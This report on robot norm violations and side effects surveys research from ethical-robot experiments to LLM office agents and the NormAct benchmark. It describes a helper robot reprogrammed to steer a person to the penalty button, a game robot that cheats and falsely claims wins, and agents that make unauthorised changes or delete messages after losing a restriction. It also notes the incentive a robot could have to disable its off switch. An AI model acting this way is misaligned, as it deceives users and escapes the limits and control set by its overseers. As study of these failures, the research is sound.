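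Moral reasoning cannot make up for misread facts. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a very basic moral machine, a car that swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians when a crash is unavoidable. Such a car may swerve into the wrong lane if its camera misidentifies two pedestrians as lampposts.

Even a robot that recognised norms perfectly could act badly by following them, because a norm is only what a community expects, and communities can expect bad things. If people in an office routinely ask women to make the coffee, a robot that learned from watching them might start directing visitors to the nearest woman. People may also follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each wrongly believes that the others approve. Social psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. A robot that watched staff stay at their desks until eight every evening would learn that this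 is expected, and scheduling its cleaning for half past eight would make the habit look a little more official. Norms also differ between groups and go out of date. Asking users to vote on them does not solve this, since a majority can choose rules that are unfair to everyone else.

This is a strong argument against making robots obey or enforce whatever norms they find, but a weaker argument against making them notice when they have broken one. A robot that tells its owner "visitors seem to expect this, and I did something else" leaves the owner free to decide that the visitors are wrong.

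### An ethical robot with one line changed

A separate worry is that the mechanisms that make a robot behave ethically would work equally well to make it behave unethically. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a human and the other was its helper. The floor had two "buttons", one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The researchers told the helper which was which, while the "human" walked towards one of them.

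About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, and it scored each robot's predicted position with the formula

*q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>),

where *d* is here the distance from the wrong button rather than a detection probability. With distances in metres, a robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08 and a robot half a metre away from it about 0.92. The helper then took the action with the highest overall value, provided that the best and worst differed by more than 0.2.

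The robot's behavior depended on how the program calculated that overall value, and only that one line of code differed between versions. When the value was the human's score, the robot waved and pointed whenever the human headed for the wrong button. When it was the robot's own score, the robot went for the reward itself and ignored the human. When it was the negative of the human's score, the robot pointed the human to the wrong button.

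The demonstration is neat but small. The "human" was programmed to follow the helper's advice every time, whereas a person would probably stop after losing twice. An overhead camera system also tracked both robots' positions, so the helper avoided the perceptual problems it would face on a street. The basic point still holds. To protect a person's interests, a machine needs a model of them, and whoever controls the machine can use that model against the person. If the helper had also used this value to check its own conduct, the aggressive version would have given its most harmful behaviour the highest rating.

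Winfield used to think that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he says he is no longer sure. He worries about dishonest manufacturers, about users or technicians who choose bad settings, and above all about hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by altering a few rules. Any robot can be vulnerable to hacking, but he thinks an explicitly ethical one is easier to attack because so much of its behaviour depends on those few rules.

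These risks are serious for a robot whose ethical rules control what it does. They are smaller for one that only reports violations, since a hacker who inverted its rules would get false or missing reports rather than a weapon. The 2016 paper proposes that a robot shut down if it fails to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, while the 2018 article has it carry on without them. The 2018 design could stop a robot from registering its violations while it is still moving among people who don't know that anything has changed.

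### What a clean record shows

If people can only rely on a robot, rather than trust it, its record matters a great deal. The philosopher Erica Neely says in Poulsen and colleagues' collection that we trust even other people based on what they do most of the time, although they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Starship likewise appealed to its robots' record when it said that they had passed the Tallinn crossing successfully more than 4,000 times.

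Suppose for the moment that "successfully" means without a violation. Let *p* be the probability that a robot breaks a norm on any one crossing, and assume that the crossings are independent, so that what happens on one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of 4,000 crossings without a violation is then (1 − *p*)<sup>4,000</sup>. How large could *p* be before such a record became surprising? By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

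*p* ≈ 3/4,000 = 0.075 per cent,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the robots break a norm on no more than about one crossing in 1,300.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every violation. If people notice each one with probability *d* (the detection probability again), the record limits *p* × *d*, so the limit on *p* becomes 3/(4,000 × *d*). If we assume that people notice one violation in ten, the limit rises to 0.75 per cent, or about 30 violations at this one junction. The accident makes little difference. With one noticed violation in about 4,000 crossings, the limit is roughly 0.12 per cent if people notice every violation and 1.2 per cent if they notice a tenth.

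The strength of the evidence depends on the number of crossings multiplied by *d*. At *d* = 0.1, a record of 4,000 crossings is no better evidence than 400 crossings properly checked on video. A company could learn as much about how often its robots run red lights from a few days spent checking a random sample of recordings as from years of hearing no complaints. If "successfully" only means that the robot reached the other side, *d* is close to zero and the record sets no useful limit.

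The independence assumption is also doubtful. Suppose only 100 of the 4,000 crossings took place in the conditions Starship blames for the misreading. The limit for an evening like the one in question is then 3/100, or 3 per cent, even if people notice everything. The other 3,900 crossings are very little evidence about such an evening. Software updates cause a similar problem, because part of the record may come from a program that no robot runs any more. A lift's record is better evidence because its next trip will be much like its last, and passengers complain when something goes wrong.

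### Do people trust the right robots?

Ordinary people judge a robot by what they see, not by calculating limits on *p*. A few experiments have tested how people judge a robot that breaks norms in front of them.

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, had 80 people from around Yale University play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot, which an operator controlled from outside the room. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, its response depended on the player's group. In one group of 20, it cheated by changing its hand gesture and announcing that it had won. In the other groups, it swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or, as a control, stretched its hand.

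All three violations produced more visible emotion than the hand-stretching did. People mostly found the swearing and the insults funny. Cheating provoked more anger, confusion and surprise, and also made people talk more to the robot. On average, 35 per cent of what players in the cheating group said to it came in the two rounds where it cheated, compared with about 7 per cent in the equivalent rounds for the control group. Afterwards, the cheating group rated the robot as less fair and less honest than the other groups did. They were also more likely than the control group to describe it as having beliefs, intentions or desires, and one complained of its "smug attitude".

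The cheating robot had no attitude towards its cheating and, as far as the paper describes it, no software that registered cheating as a breach. The players saw a violation and inferred a mind that had intended it. That mistake could do harm on a pavement, where someone who assumes that a robot knows what it has done may also assume that it will tell its owners, and so not tell them herself. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured what players said and felt, and they never had to depend on the robot. It also didn't compare deliberate cheating with an honest mistake, such as misreading the player's hand.

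Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception*, measured trust directly. Participants competed in a scavenger hunt. For one group, the robot cheated, made loud noises and broke other norms, while for the control group it followed them. The first group was well aware of the violations, and the two groups differed in trust, enjoyment and discomfort. Lawrence's thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, reports that the violations lowered trust and enjoyment and raised discomfort. He also recorded participants' skin conductance and heart rate, and says the changes were consistent with their answers.

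So people do trust a robot less when they see it violate norms. But because one group saw all the bad behaviour and the other saw none, the comparison can't separate the effect of the cheating from that of the noise. It also doesn't measure the effect of violations that people miss. If those don't affect trust, as one would expect, people would base their trust on the noticed rate *p* × *d* rather than *p*, which is the same error a company makes when it relies on its complaints file.

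None of these robots acknowledged what it had done. The nearest evidence concerns robots that recognise *other people's* violations. On the blog of Hanken, a Finnish business school, a marketing professor describes showing people encounters between a service robot and an office worker. In one, the worker claimed to be preparing a presentation but was watching pornography. In another, he coughed all over a bowl of fruit. The robot either condemned him or showed no sign of understanding. Viewers rated the judgemental robot more highly and thought it gave better service, though the professor had half expected them to find it creepy.

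These experiments did not separate understanding a norm from condemning its violation, so viewers may have liked either. Viewers were also watching somebody else being reprimanded. When a robot admits its own faults, the admission is also evidence against it. For example, if two robots each run ten red lights, one might detect and report nine of its violations, while the other detects none and a passer-by reports one. The first robot's record would look nine times as bad, although its engineers are the ones who know what to fix. A useful experiment would give people both robots, with the same faults, and see which one they let carry something breakable.

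## Why does a robot pursuing a goal fail to notice its side effects?

A household robot has to carry a box across a living room. The shortest route crosses a pale rug, and the robot's wheels are muddy. The robot drives over the rug, puts down the box and records a success. No part of it malfunctioned. Its planner found the most efficient way to finish the task, and the mud didn't affect the choice of route because the planner's description of the room doesn't include dirt.

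The example adapts one from Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020). They argue that every description of the real world is incomplete, and that a robot's actions can affect what its designers left out as easily as what they included.

### How a planner overlooks a rug

Roboticists often write a planning problem down as a *Markov decision process*, which has four main parts:

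- the *states* *S*, which are all the situations the robot can tell apart;
- the *actions* *A*, such as moving one square to the left;
- the *transition probabilities* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- the *costs* *C*(*s*, *a*), which might measure time or energy. (Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.)

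The planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal. If *V*(*s*) is that lowest cost starting from *s*, then *V* is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

*V*(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′) ].

In words, the cost from here is the cost of the best next action plus the expected cost from wherever that action leads.

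Everything in this equation depends on the states. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a simulation in which a state consists of the robot's two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. A robot that has just left a clean rug is therefore in the same state as one that has just left a filthy rug, so the dirt cannot worsen any plan's score. A log of these states would not record the dirt either, so an engineer could not find ruined rugs by searching it.

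Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each step and a penalty of 20 to leaving the task undone, because the owner wants the box moved. Carrying the box over the rug takes 4 steps. Going around the rug takes 6 steps and requires pushing a chair aside. The robot crosses the rug because 4 is the lowest total penalty.

A better planner would not help, because it would find the shortcut every time, while a worse one might sometimes take the long way and spare the rug by accident. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that write software. Requirements and models of the environment had gaps long before these agents existed, but the agents search so systematically that they are more likely to exploit those gaps.

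Adding dirt to the model works well for a known problem with one rug, but AI researchers have known since the 1960s that such additions have no natural end. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work as expected, and the *ramification problem* is that nobody can list all its indirect effects. Mud on the rug, for example, may get onto a sock and then onto the sofa. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that, in practice, designers may not think of an effect, the robot may end up in a home unlike the ones where they tested it, and owners differ in what they mind.

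A robot can also fail to notice its side effects when its objective is correct. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' goal of not running into things was sound, but they lacked the knowledge that a gull will move if a car edges towards it. Their engineers later added that knowledge.

### Seven properties of a side effect

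Saisubramanian and colleagues classify *negative* side effects, the ones people object to, by seven properties. The last column applies them to the rug.

| Property | Possible values | The muddy rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | An annoyance and a cleaning bill |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A cleaner can reverse it, but the robot can't |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, because there is a way round |
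| Frequency | Common or rare | Common in a home full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | Certain whenever the wheels are muddy |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | None, because the model has no dirt |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | The robot still delivers the box |

Exclusivity and observability matter most for unaware violations. If the rug had jammed the robot's wheels, the task would have failed and someone would have come to check.

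A robot may observe a side effect without recognising it as one, just as a clear picture of a red light is not enough to reveal a violation. A robot that also vacuums might have a variable for dirt, and might even schedule a cleaning, though nothing in its software marks the dirty rug as damage. The robot therefore needs both the missing variable and a penalty or norm attached to it.

The right remedy depends on how severe the side effect is. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough for a company to withdraw the product. They expect safety-critical effects to lead to a redesign and thorough new tests, and they look for ways to address the others by adjusting robots already in use.

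Their survey also shows that the early remedies were narrow. Eight of the ten methods it compares handle only side effects that occur every time the conditions are right, so they would not cover a robot that scratches the wall on one slip in five.

### Charging the robot for its impact

Since nobody can list everything a robot might damage, some researchers have tried an *impact penalty*, which penalizes the robot for change in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the robot's reward a weighted measure of how far the world has moved from some *baseline*. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

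In the rug example, let the weight be *b*. Crossing the rug has an impact of 1, and going round has an impact of 0.5 because of the chair. Doing nothing has no impact. The total costs are then

- over the rug: 4 + *b*
- round the rug: 6 + 0.5*b*
- task undone: 20.

Crossing the rug ties with going round it at *b* = 4, and going round it ties with leaving the box where it is at *b* = 28. So the robot crosses the rug if *b* is below 4 and leaves the box if *b* is above 28. It goes round if *b* is between 4 and 28, which gives the designer a wide range to aim for.

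If the model leaves out dirt, the route over the rug has no predicted impact, so its total is 4 whatever the value of *b*. The chair is still on the robot's map, so the total for the way round is still 6 + 0.5*b*. At *b* = 10 the robot compares 4 with 11 and crosses the rug. The penalty does not protect the rug and makes the alternative look worse, because it applies only to harm that the model includes.

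Tuning the weight does not reveal the problem. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does something useful. This works if the model includes dirt, because the robot does nothing at *b* = 40 and goes round the rug once *b* falls below 28. But if the model leaves dirt out, the robot crosses the rug on the first trial, at *b* = 40, and the designer would probably conclude that even an extremely cautious robot gets its work done.

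The impacts of 1 and 0.5 are assumed. A real method has to calculate them, which requires a baseline and a way to measure distance from it. Both choices can go wrong in surprising ways, as Krakovna and colleagues show in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares.

One natural baseline is the world as the robot found it. In a gridworld sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to stop him. Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. In a second gridworld, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting the reward, the robot puts it back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline.

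Their preferred baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, and follows both cases forward to catch delayed effects. This removes both incentives, but the baseline still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

To measure distance, they ask how many states the robot can no longer reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be 1 if the robot can get from state *x* to state *y* and 0 if it can't. (In another version, *R* shrinks with the number of steps.) The *relative reachability* penalty for being in state *s<sub>t</sub>* instead of the baseline *s*′<sub>*t*</sub> is the average loss over all states *s*:

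*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max( *R*(*s*′<sub>*t*</sub>; *s*) − *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*; *s*), 0 ).

If the model includes whether the rug is clean, about half of its states have a clean rug. Crossing the rug makes all of them unreachable, because the robot cannot wash a rug, so the penalty is about 0.5. If the model has no dirt, crossing the rug makes no state unreachable and the penalty is zero.

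Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the robot could still achieve if it had other goals. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions, and let *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward it could collect under the *i*-th of them after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> | *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅) |,

which they then divide by Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅) to make the scale comparable across situations. The idea behind this *attainable utility* method is that serious damage gets in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint is a nuisance for anyone who needs a clean factory floor, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue other goals will probably protect the one its designers forgot to mention. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, since a robot that disabled its own off switch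 would become better able to achieve nearly everything.

The researchers were surprised that the auxiliary goals could be random. They normally used 30, but as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. As they say, the method avoids side effects without anyone specifying what counts as one, but somebody still has to specify what the robot can tell apart. Each goal is a function of states, so if a clean rug and a dirty rug are the same state, no goal can favour one over the other, and adding more random goals would not help. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that such methods need a state representation good enough to calculate the deviations.

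In the gridworld experiments, the results depended heavily on the details of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (what the designers feared) to 1 (what they wanted). A robot without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, but with relative reachability and the wrong baseline, it could score 0 in either. In a third world, where the shortest path wedges a box in a corner for good, the robot without a penalty scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to 1. Both penalties performed well in all three worlds only with a suitable baseline. Turner and colleagues also found the equivalent of *b* = 28, since a robot in their set-up with a weight above 1 never finished its task.

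The other obstacle is the number of states, because relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of them. A room of 15 by 15 squares with one box has 450 states, or about 200,000 pairs. Each new yes-or-no variable, such as whether the rug is clean, doubles the states and quadruples the pairs, so ten of them bring the total to more than 200 billion pairs. Adding variables would let the penalty protect more things, but it also makes the penalty harder to calculate. Krakovna's group says the exact version is not practical beyond gridworlds.

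Later work has made such penalties easier to scale. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. It described side effects as a large unsolved problem and judged that neither penalty was ready for such a world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied attainable utility in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Its successor, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the *Q*-values with any scoring function and adjusts the weight while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A designer would then not have to guess *b*. But the guarantee is only as good as the process that identifies undesirable outcomes, and a process that misses a dirty rug will count that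 trip as fine.

### Learning from corrections

A person in the room can see the mud that the robot misses. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies how a machine could use such a person's help to find out where its model is inadequate. The main example is a car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the car's software cannot tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over.

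A *blind spot* is a state in which the robot's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state to the robot. A single objection proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it isn't. Suppose the robot's wheels are muddy on one trip in twenty, at random. An owner who watches twenty trips still has a 36 per cent chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of seeing nothing wrong.

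The method collects people's reactions to the machine's actions, estimates how noisy those reactions are, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody has commented on. Because bad cases are rare, the researchers weight them more heavily in training and then recalibrate the probabilities. In two simple game worlds, the classifier predicted blind spots better than the alternatives the researchers tried, and the machine could use its predictions to decide when to ask for help.

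Retraining the robot to act differently would not fully solve the problem, because crossing is fine only when its wheels are clean, and the robot can't tell whether they are clean or muddy. Any fixed rule will therefore sometimes be wrong. A warning that the robot makes mistakes here is still useful.

The form of the feedback also affects what the robot learns. A correction shows directly that an action was unacceptable, but a demonstration is more ambiguous. If the owner carries a box round the rug herself, she may be protecting the rug or just wanting to look out of the window on the way. If she never goes near the rug, the robot may learn nothing about it from her demonstration.

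This assumes that blind spots go together with something the robot can detect. Ambulances tend to be large, so vehicle size is a useful clue. A rug covers certain squares, so the robot's position is a good clue until someone moves the rug. There may be no clue to the mud, because whether the wheels are dirty depends on whether the robot was in the garden an hour ago, and a state that includes only its position and the box doesn't record that.

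A robot can also learn a penalty from feedback without observing the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method from their earlier work in which the robot learns from people's feedback how bad an action was, then reduces the total penalty as far as a fixed allowance permits. The robot would go round the rug if allowed two extra steps, but would keep crossing it if allowed only one, because the task comes first. They therefore don't recommend the method for safety-critical side effects.

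Unlike impact penalties, feedback can teach a robot to avoid a side effect that its model has no variable for. But somebody has to notice the damage and connect it with the right action. An owner who finds mud in the evening, after the robot has made thirty trips, may not know which trip caused it.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

She could also put a plastic sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein developed this idea into a method called *environment shaping*, which is similar to the envelopment discussed earlier. They note that Amazon has covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Amazon did this to help the robots do their job, whereas environment shaping aims to limit the harm robots cause while doing theirs.

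Their method has two parties. The *actor* is the robot, which plans for its task and has no information about side effects. The *designer* is usually the user rather than the engineer who built the robot. They share a map of the room. The robot supplies some sample routes, and the designer estimates the damage these would do. If it is more than she will tolerate, she picks the change to the room with the highest utility:

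utility = damage before − damage after − cost of the change.

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task within an agreed allowance, or if the damage hasn't gone down, the designer undoes the change and tries another. In the rug example, a sheet that costs 0.2 and prevents all the damage has a utility of 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A barrier across the rug might cost the same, but the robot would have to go around the rug, which takes two more steps and moves the chair.

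Covering the rug with a sheet also leaves the robot's plan unchanged, because nothing in the plan depends on the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change *policy-preserving*, and they prove that a change has this property if it affects only features that the robot's policy ignores. The gap in the robot's model therefore lets the owner alter the rug without risk of confusing the robot.

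The researchers tested the method in simulation on a 15-by-15 grid, where the robot lost 5 points for pushing a box over a rug or knocking over a vase. The designer had 24 possible changes, including moving the vase into a corner and removing the rug. After at most five sample routes, the designer could choose a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's policy. Considering three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24.

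For comparison, a simulated person approved or rejected the robot's individual actions, making up to 500 judgements. When the robot applied each rejection only to that action, the feedback worked no better than having no remedy. The robot avoided the rejected action but chose another that was just as harmful, much as a robot told not to cross one part of a rug might cross another part. The feedback did help when the robot generalised from it to similar situations.

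In a second simulation, up to 300 cars drove over potholes, and feedback sometimes worked as well as shaping when there were few cars. But someone has to watch each car to give it feedback, whereas filling a pothole helps every car that passes.

The researchers also asked people whether they would tolerate side effects or help prevent them, and analysed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 77 per cent said they would tolerate a robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 74 per cent would put up a protective sheet. Of those, 64 per cent would pay 10 dollars for it. For the car, 92.5 per cent were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits its speed. The respondents were answering about imagined products and had just read a description of the problem. An owner who hasn't been told that her robot is wetting the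 wall behind the sofa wouldn't know to cover it.

The method assumes that the side effects are not safety-critical and that the user can rearrange the surroundings. The second assumption holds for a family that can cover its rug, but not for Starship, which cannot move a shopkeeper's billboard. Shaping also doesn't make the robot aware of its side effects, so if the family buys a second rug, the robot will cross that one too.

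### The same problem in software

Much recent work on side effects is about software agents built on language models. These agents read emails, move appointments and update records, and can do all this correctly while also changing something they shouldn't.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 office tasks each, specified in advance which changes the user had authorised, and used a program to check every change a model made against that list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and a model may also add a comment to an internal ticket about the same outage. In another, the user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the model should ask which one.

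The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. An evaluation that checked only whether the goal was achieved would have missed the changes in those successful runs. The rate was highest, at 38.8 per cent, when the request was ambiguous, although the agents had instructions to ask in such cases. Without those tasks, 4.1 per cent of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5 and 23.9 per cent.

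These figures measure missing permission rather than harm, and some of the extra changes may have been welcome. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation halves the overall rate, to 7.6 per cent. Several of the models also had successors by the time the paper appeared. The study still helps explain the mechanism, because the agents received the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system. Unlike the rug robot, which was missing a variable, they had the facts but failed to apply the limits of the request to them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) separately tests whether a model knows about a risk, whether it can identify the risk in a given case, and whether it avoids the risk when it acts.

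*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the missing dirt. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software may replace the earlier part with a summary, which can leave out a restriction. In one case, the user had told the agent not to delete any messages and to wait for confirmation. The summary omitted this, and the agent deleted three messages. Like the rug robot, it was working from a description that no longer contained what mattered. In another test, however, two models given the same incomplete summary took different final steps, so the omission alone did not determine the outcome. The rug robot's planner has only its costs to go by, whereas a language model may also have some general caution.

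These agents also complete fewer tasks when they are more cautious. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a policy of confirming before making changes. The policy reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Increasing *b* has a similar effect on the robot, which eventually stops delivering boxes.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label each tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that somebody can correct later, or does something irreversible such as sending an email. The label also lists which records the tool reads and changes. A simple program can then check an agent's log for irreversible actions that the user never confirmed, without a human judge. In one test, it found 94 unconfirmed deletions and sent messages by a small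 model before the researchers trained it. Training made small models more careful with familiar tools, but the habit carried over only partly to new ones. Models that had never seen the labels seemed to have learned which tool names call for confirmation.

This kind of check works because a computer system can log every change that goes through its tools. The maker of a "delete message" tool can also describe most of the tool's effects in a line or two. The effects of a robot command such as "drive forward one metre" are much harder to label, because they depend on the floor, the wheels and whether a dog is lying behind the door.

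## How often do current robot planners miss a norm that nobody stated?

Researchers can count an office agent's unauthorised changes from its log, which lists every change it made. A robot's log doesn't list the norms it broke, so to get a comparable count, researchers have to build scenes where they already know the norm and test whether a planner follows it when nobody mentions it.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 550 simulated scenes in which the instruction leaves out a relevant norm. In some, the robot is visiting a friend who asks for help finding a ball. The ball is in someone else's bedroom, and the door is open. The robot can go in and take the ball, or stay outside and tell the friend where it is. Both achieve the goal, but only the second respects the unstated norm that guests stay out of bedrooms.

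### The test and its scores

There are eleven kinds of task, with 50 scenes each. The planner is a language model that also accepts images. It gets a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a copy of the picture with numbered objects, the goal, and a list of possible actions, such as taking an object or speaking to someone. It replies with a sequence of actions. The simulator carries them out and returns a new picture, which the planner uses to judge whether it has finished. Each scene lasts at most three rounds. The researchers then score whether the actions reached the goal and, separately, whether they complied with the norm. Anything the planner merely writes about politeness doesn't count. The researchers also checked that every scene has a solution that both reaches the goal and complies with the norm.

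GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene, first with only the goal, then with a broad hint such as "Please follow traffic rules", and then with the rule itself. Given only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4 per cent of trials, kept the norm in 24.7 per cent and did both in 20.3 per cent. In 779 of these 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. Those trials would make up 70 per cent of the successes recorded by a company that logged only completed tasks.

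The table shows how often the planners kept each norm, in per cent.

| Norm | No hint | Broad hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Offer an elderly person the seat first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Turn off the tap | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
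| Go up to someone before talking to them | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
| Cross the road at the crossing | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Speak to a person who is in the way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Leave other people's belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| All | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

The norms about the mop, the bowl and the tap all require tidying up after the main job. Without a hint, the planners followed these norms in 7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 31 per cent for the other eight. Since the planner decides when it has finished, it may stop once the floor is clean, wherever the mop is. The mop's position is then a side effect in the sense used earlier, because the goal doesn't include it.

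The figure of 24.7 per cent makes the planners look somewhat worse than they are. A robot that stands still in the queue scene breaks no norm, but it fails the norm test because it never joined the queue, so the 779 trials are a better count of violations. Zhao and colleagues also give no human baseline, and many people would eat the bread and leave the bowl until later.

The scores also don't measure how often a robot would break norms at work, because every scene contains a norm that the planner can break on the way to its goal. Nobody has measured how common such situations are. If they arose on one errand in a hundred, and planners reached the goal and broke the norm in 47 per cent of them, as they did here, this would happen on about one errand in 200.

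### Where the ignorance lies

Broad hints such as "Please follow traffic rules" raised planners' overall compliance from 24.7 to 43.9 per cent. These hints don't state the rules themselves, so at least part of the problem is that planners don't apply relevant knowledge they already have.

Zhao and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the failures by cause. The planner failed to infer the norm in 47.3 per cent of all trials without a hint, 32.8 per cent with a broad hint and 12.5 per cent with the rule stated. Failures labelled *goal-norm trade-off*, where the planner pursued one at the expense of the other, rose across the same three conditions, from 6.8 to 18.0 to 21.9 per cent. In the remaining failures, the planner misread the scene or didn't turn the information it had into the right action. The labels are rough, as a human reviewer who could see GPT-4o-mini's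 answers agreed with 97 of the 120 checked.

The trade-offs are clearest in the scenes about interrupting. The robot is lost and needs directions, two people are talking, and a third is free. When the researchers stated the rule, the planners' compliance rose from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which they both complied and reached the goal fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. So with the rule stated, the planners kept the norm but failed the task in half of the trials, most likely because they didn't ask anyone. The robot with a very high impact penalty behaves the same way when it leaves the box where it is.

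In the road-crossing trials, the planners used the crossing only 38.7 per cent of the time, even when the instruction told them to. The available actions let a robot move to an object but not choose a path, so a planner has to make the crossing an intermediate stop. Some of these failures may therefore come more from difficulty directing the robot's route than from ignorance of the norm.

To find out what kind of information helps, Zhao and colleagues ran further tests with Gemini 3 Pro alone. Without help, it kept the norm in 21.6 per cent of scenes. When they gave it the five most relevant-looking entries from NormBank, a collection of over 150,000 norms for everyday situations, compliance rose only to 24.5 per cent. When they instead described the relevant facts of the scene without stating the rule, for example that water was running from a tap in the sink area, compliance rose to 67.1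 per cent, nearly as high as the 70.4 per cent it reached with the rule itself.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners have more trouble identifying the relevant evidence in a scene than accessing general norms. Their experiment resembles the rough test proposed at the start of this report, which was to describe the scene correctly and see whether the robot changes its behaviour. By that test, Gemini had misread the facts. But someone who knew the norm had chosen which facts to describe, so the description also hinted at what to do. If you tell a guest that the tap is running, the guest will probably gather that you want it off. In the bedroom scenes, the description even included the sentence "You need to consider whether you should enter". A useful control would have described irrelevant facts too, such as the colour of the curtains, to see whether the planner could pick out the tap.

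The retrieval result has a weakness too, because the researchers didn't check whether the five norms fitted the scene. If the search returned norms for the wrong situation, the test is weak evidence about whether general norms are useful.

The results suggest that the planner often has a picture of the tap and some general knowledge about not wasting water, but doesn't connect them while planning how to wash its hands. This is mostly the second of the four ways of not knowing, where the software contains the norm but does not apply it. Giving the planner more rules would probably not help much.

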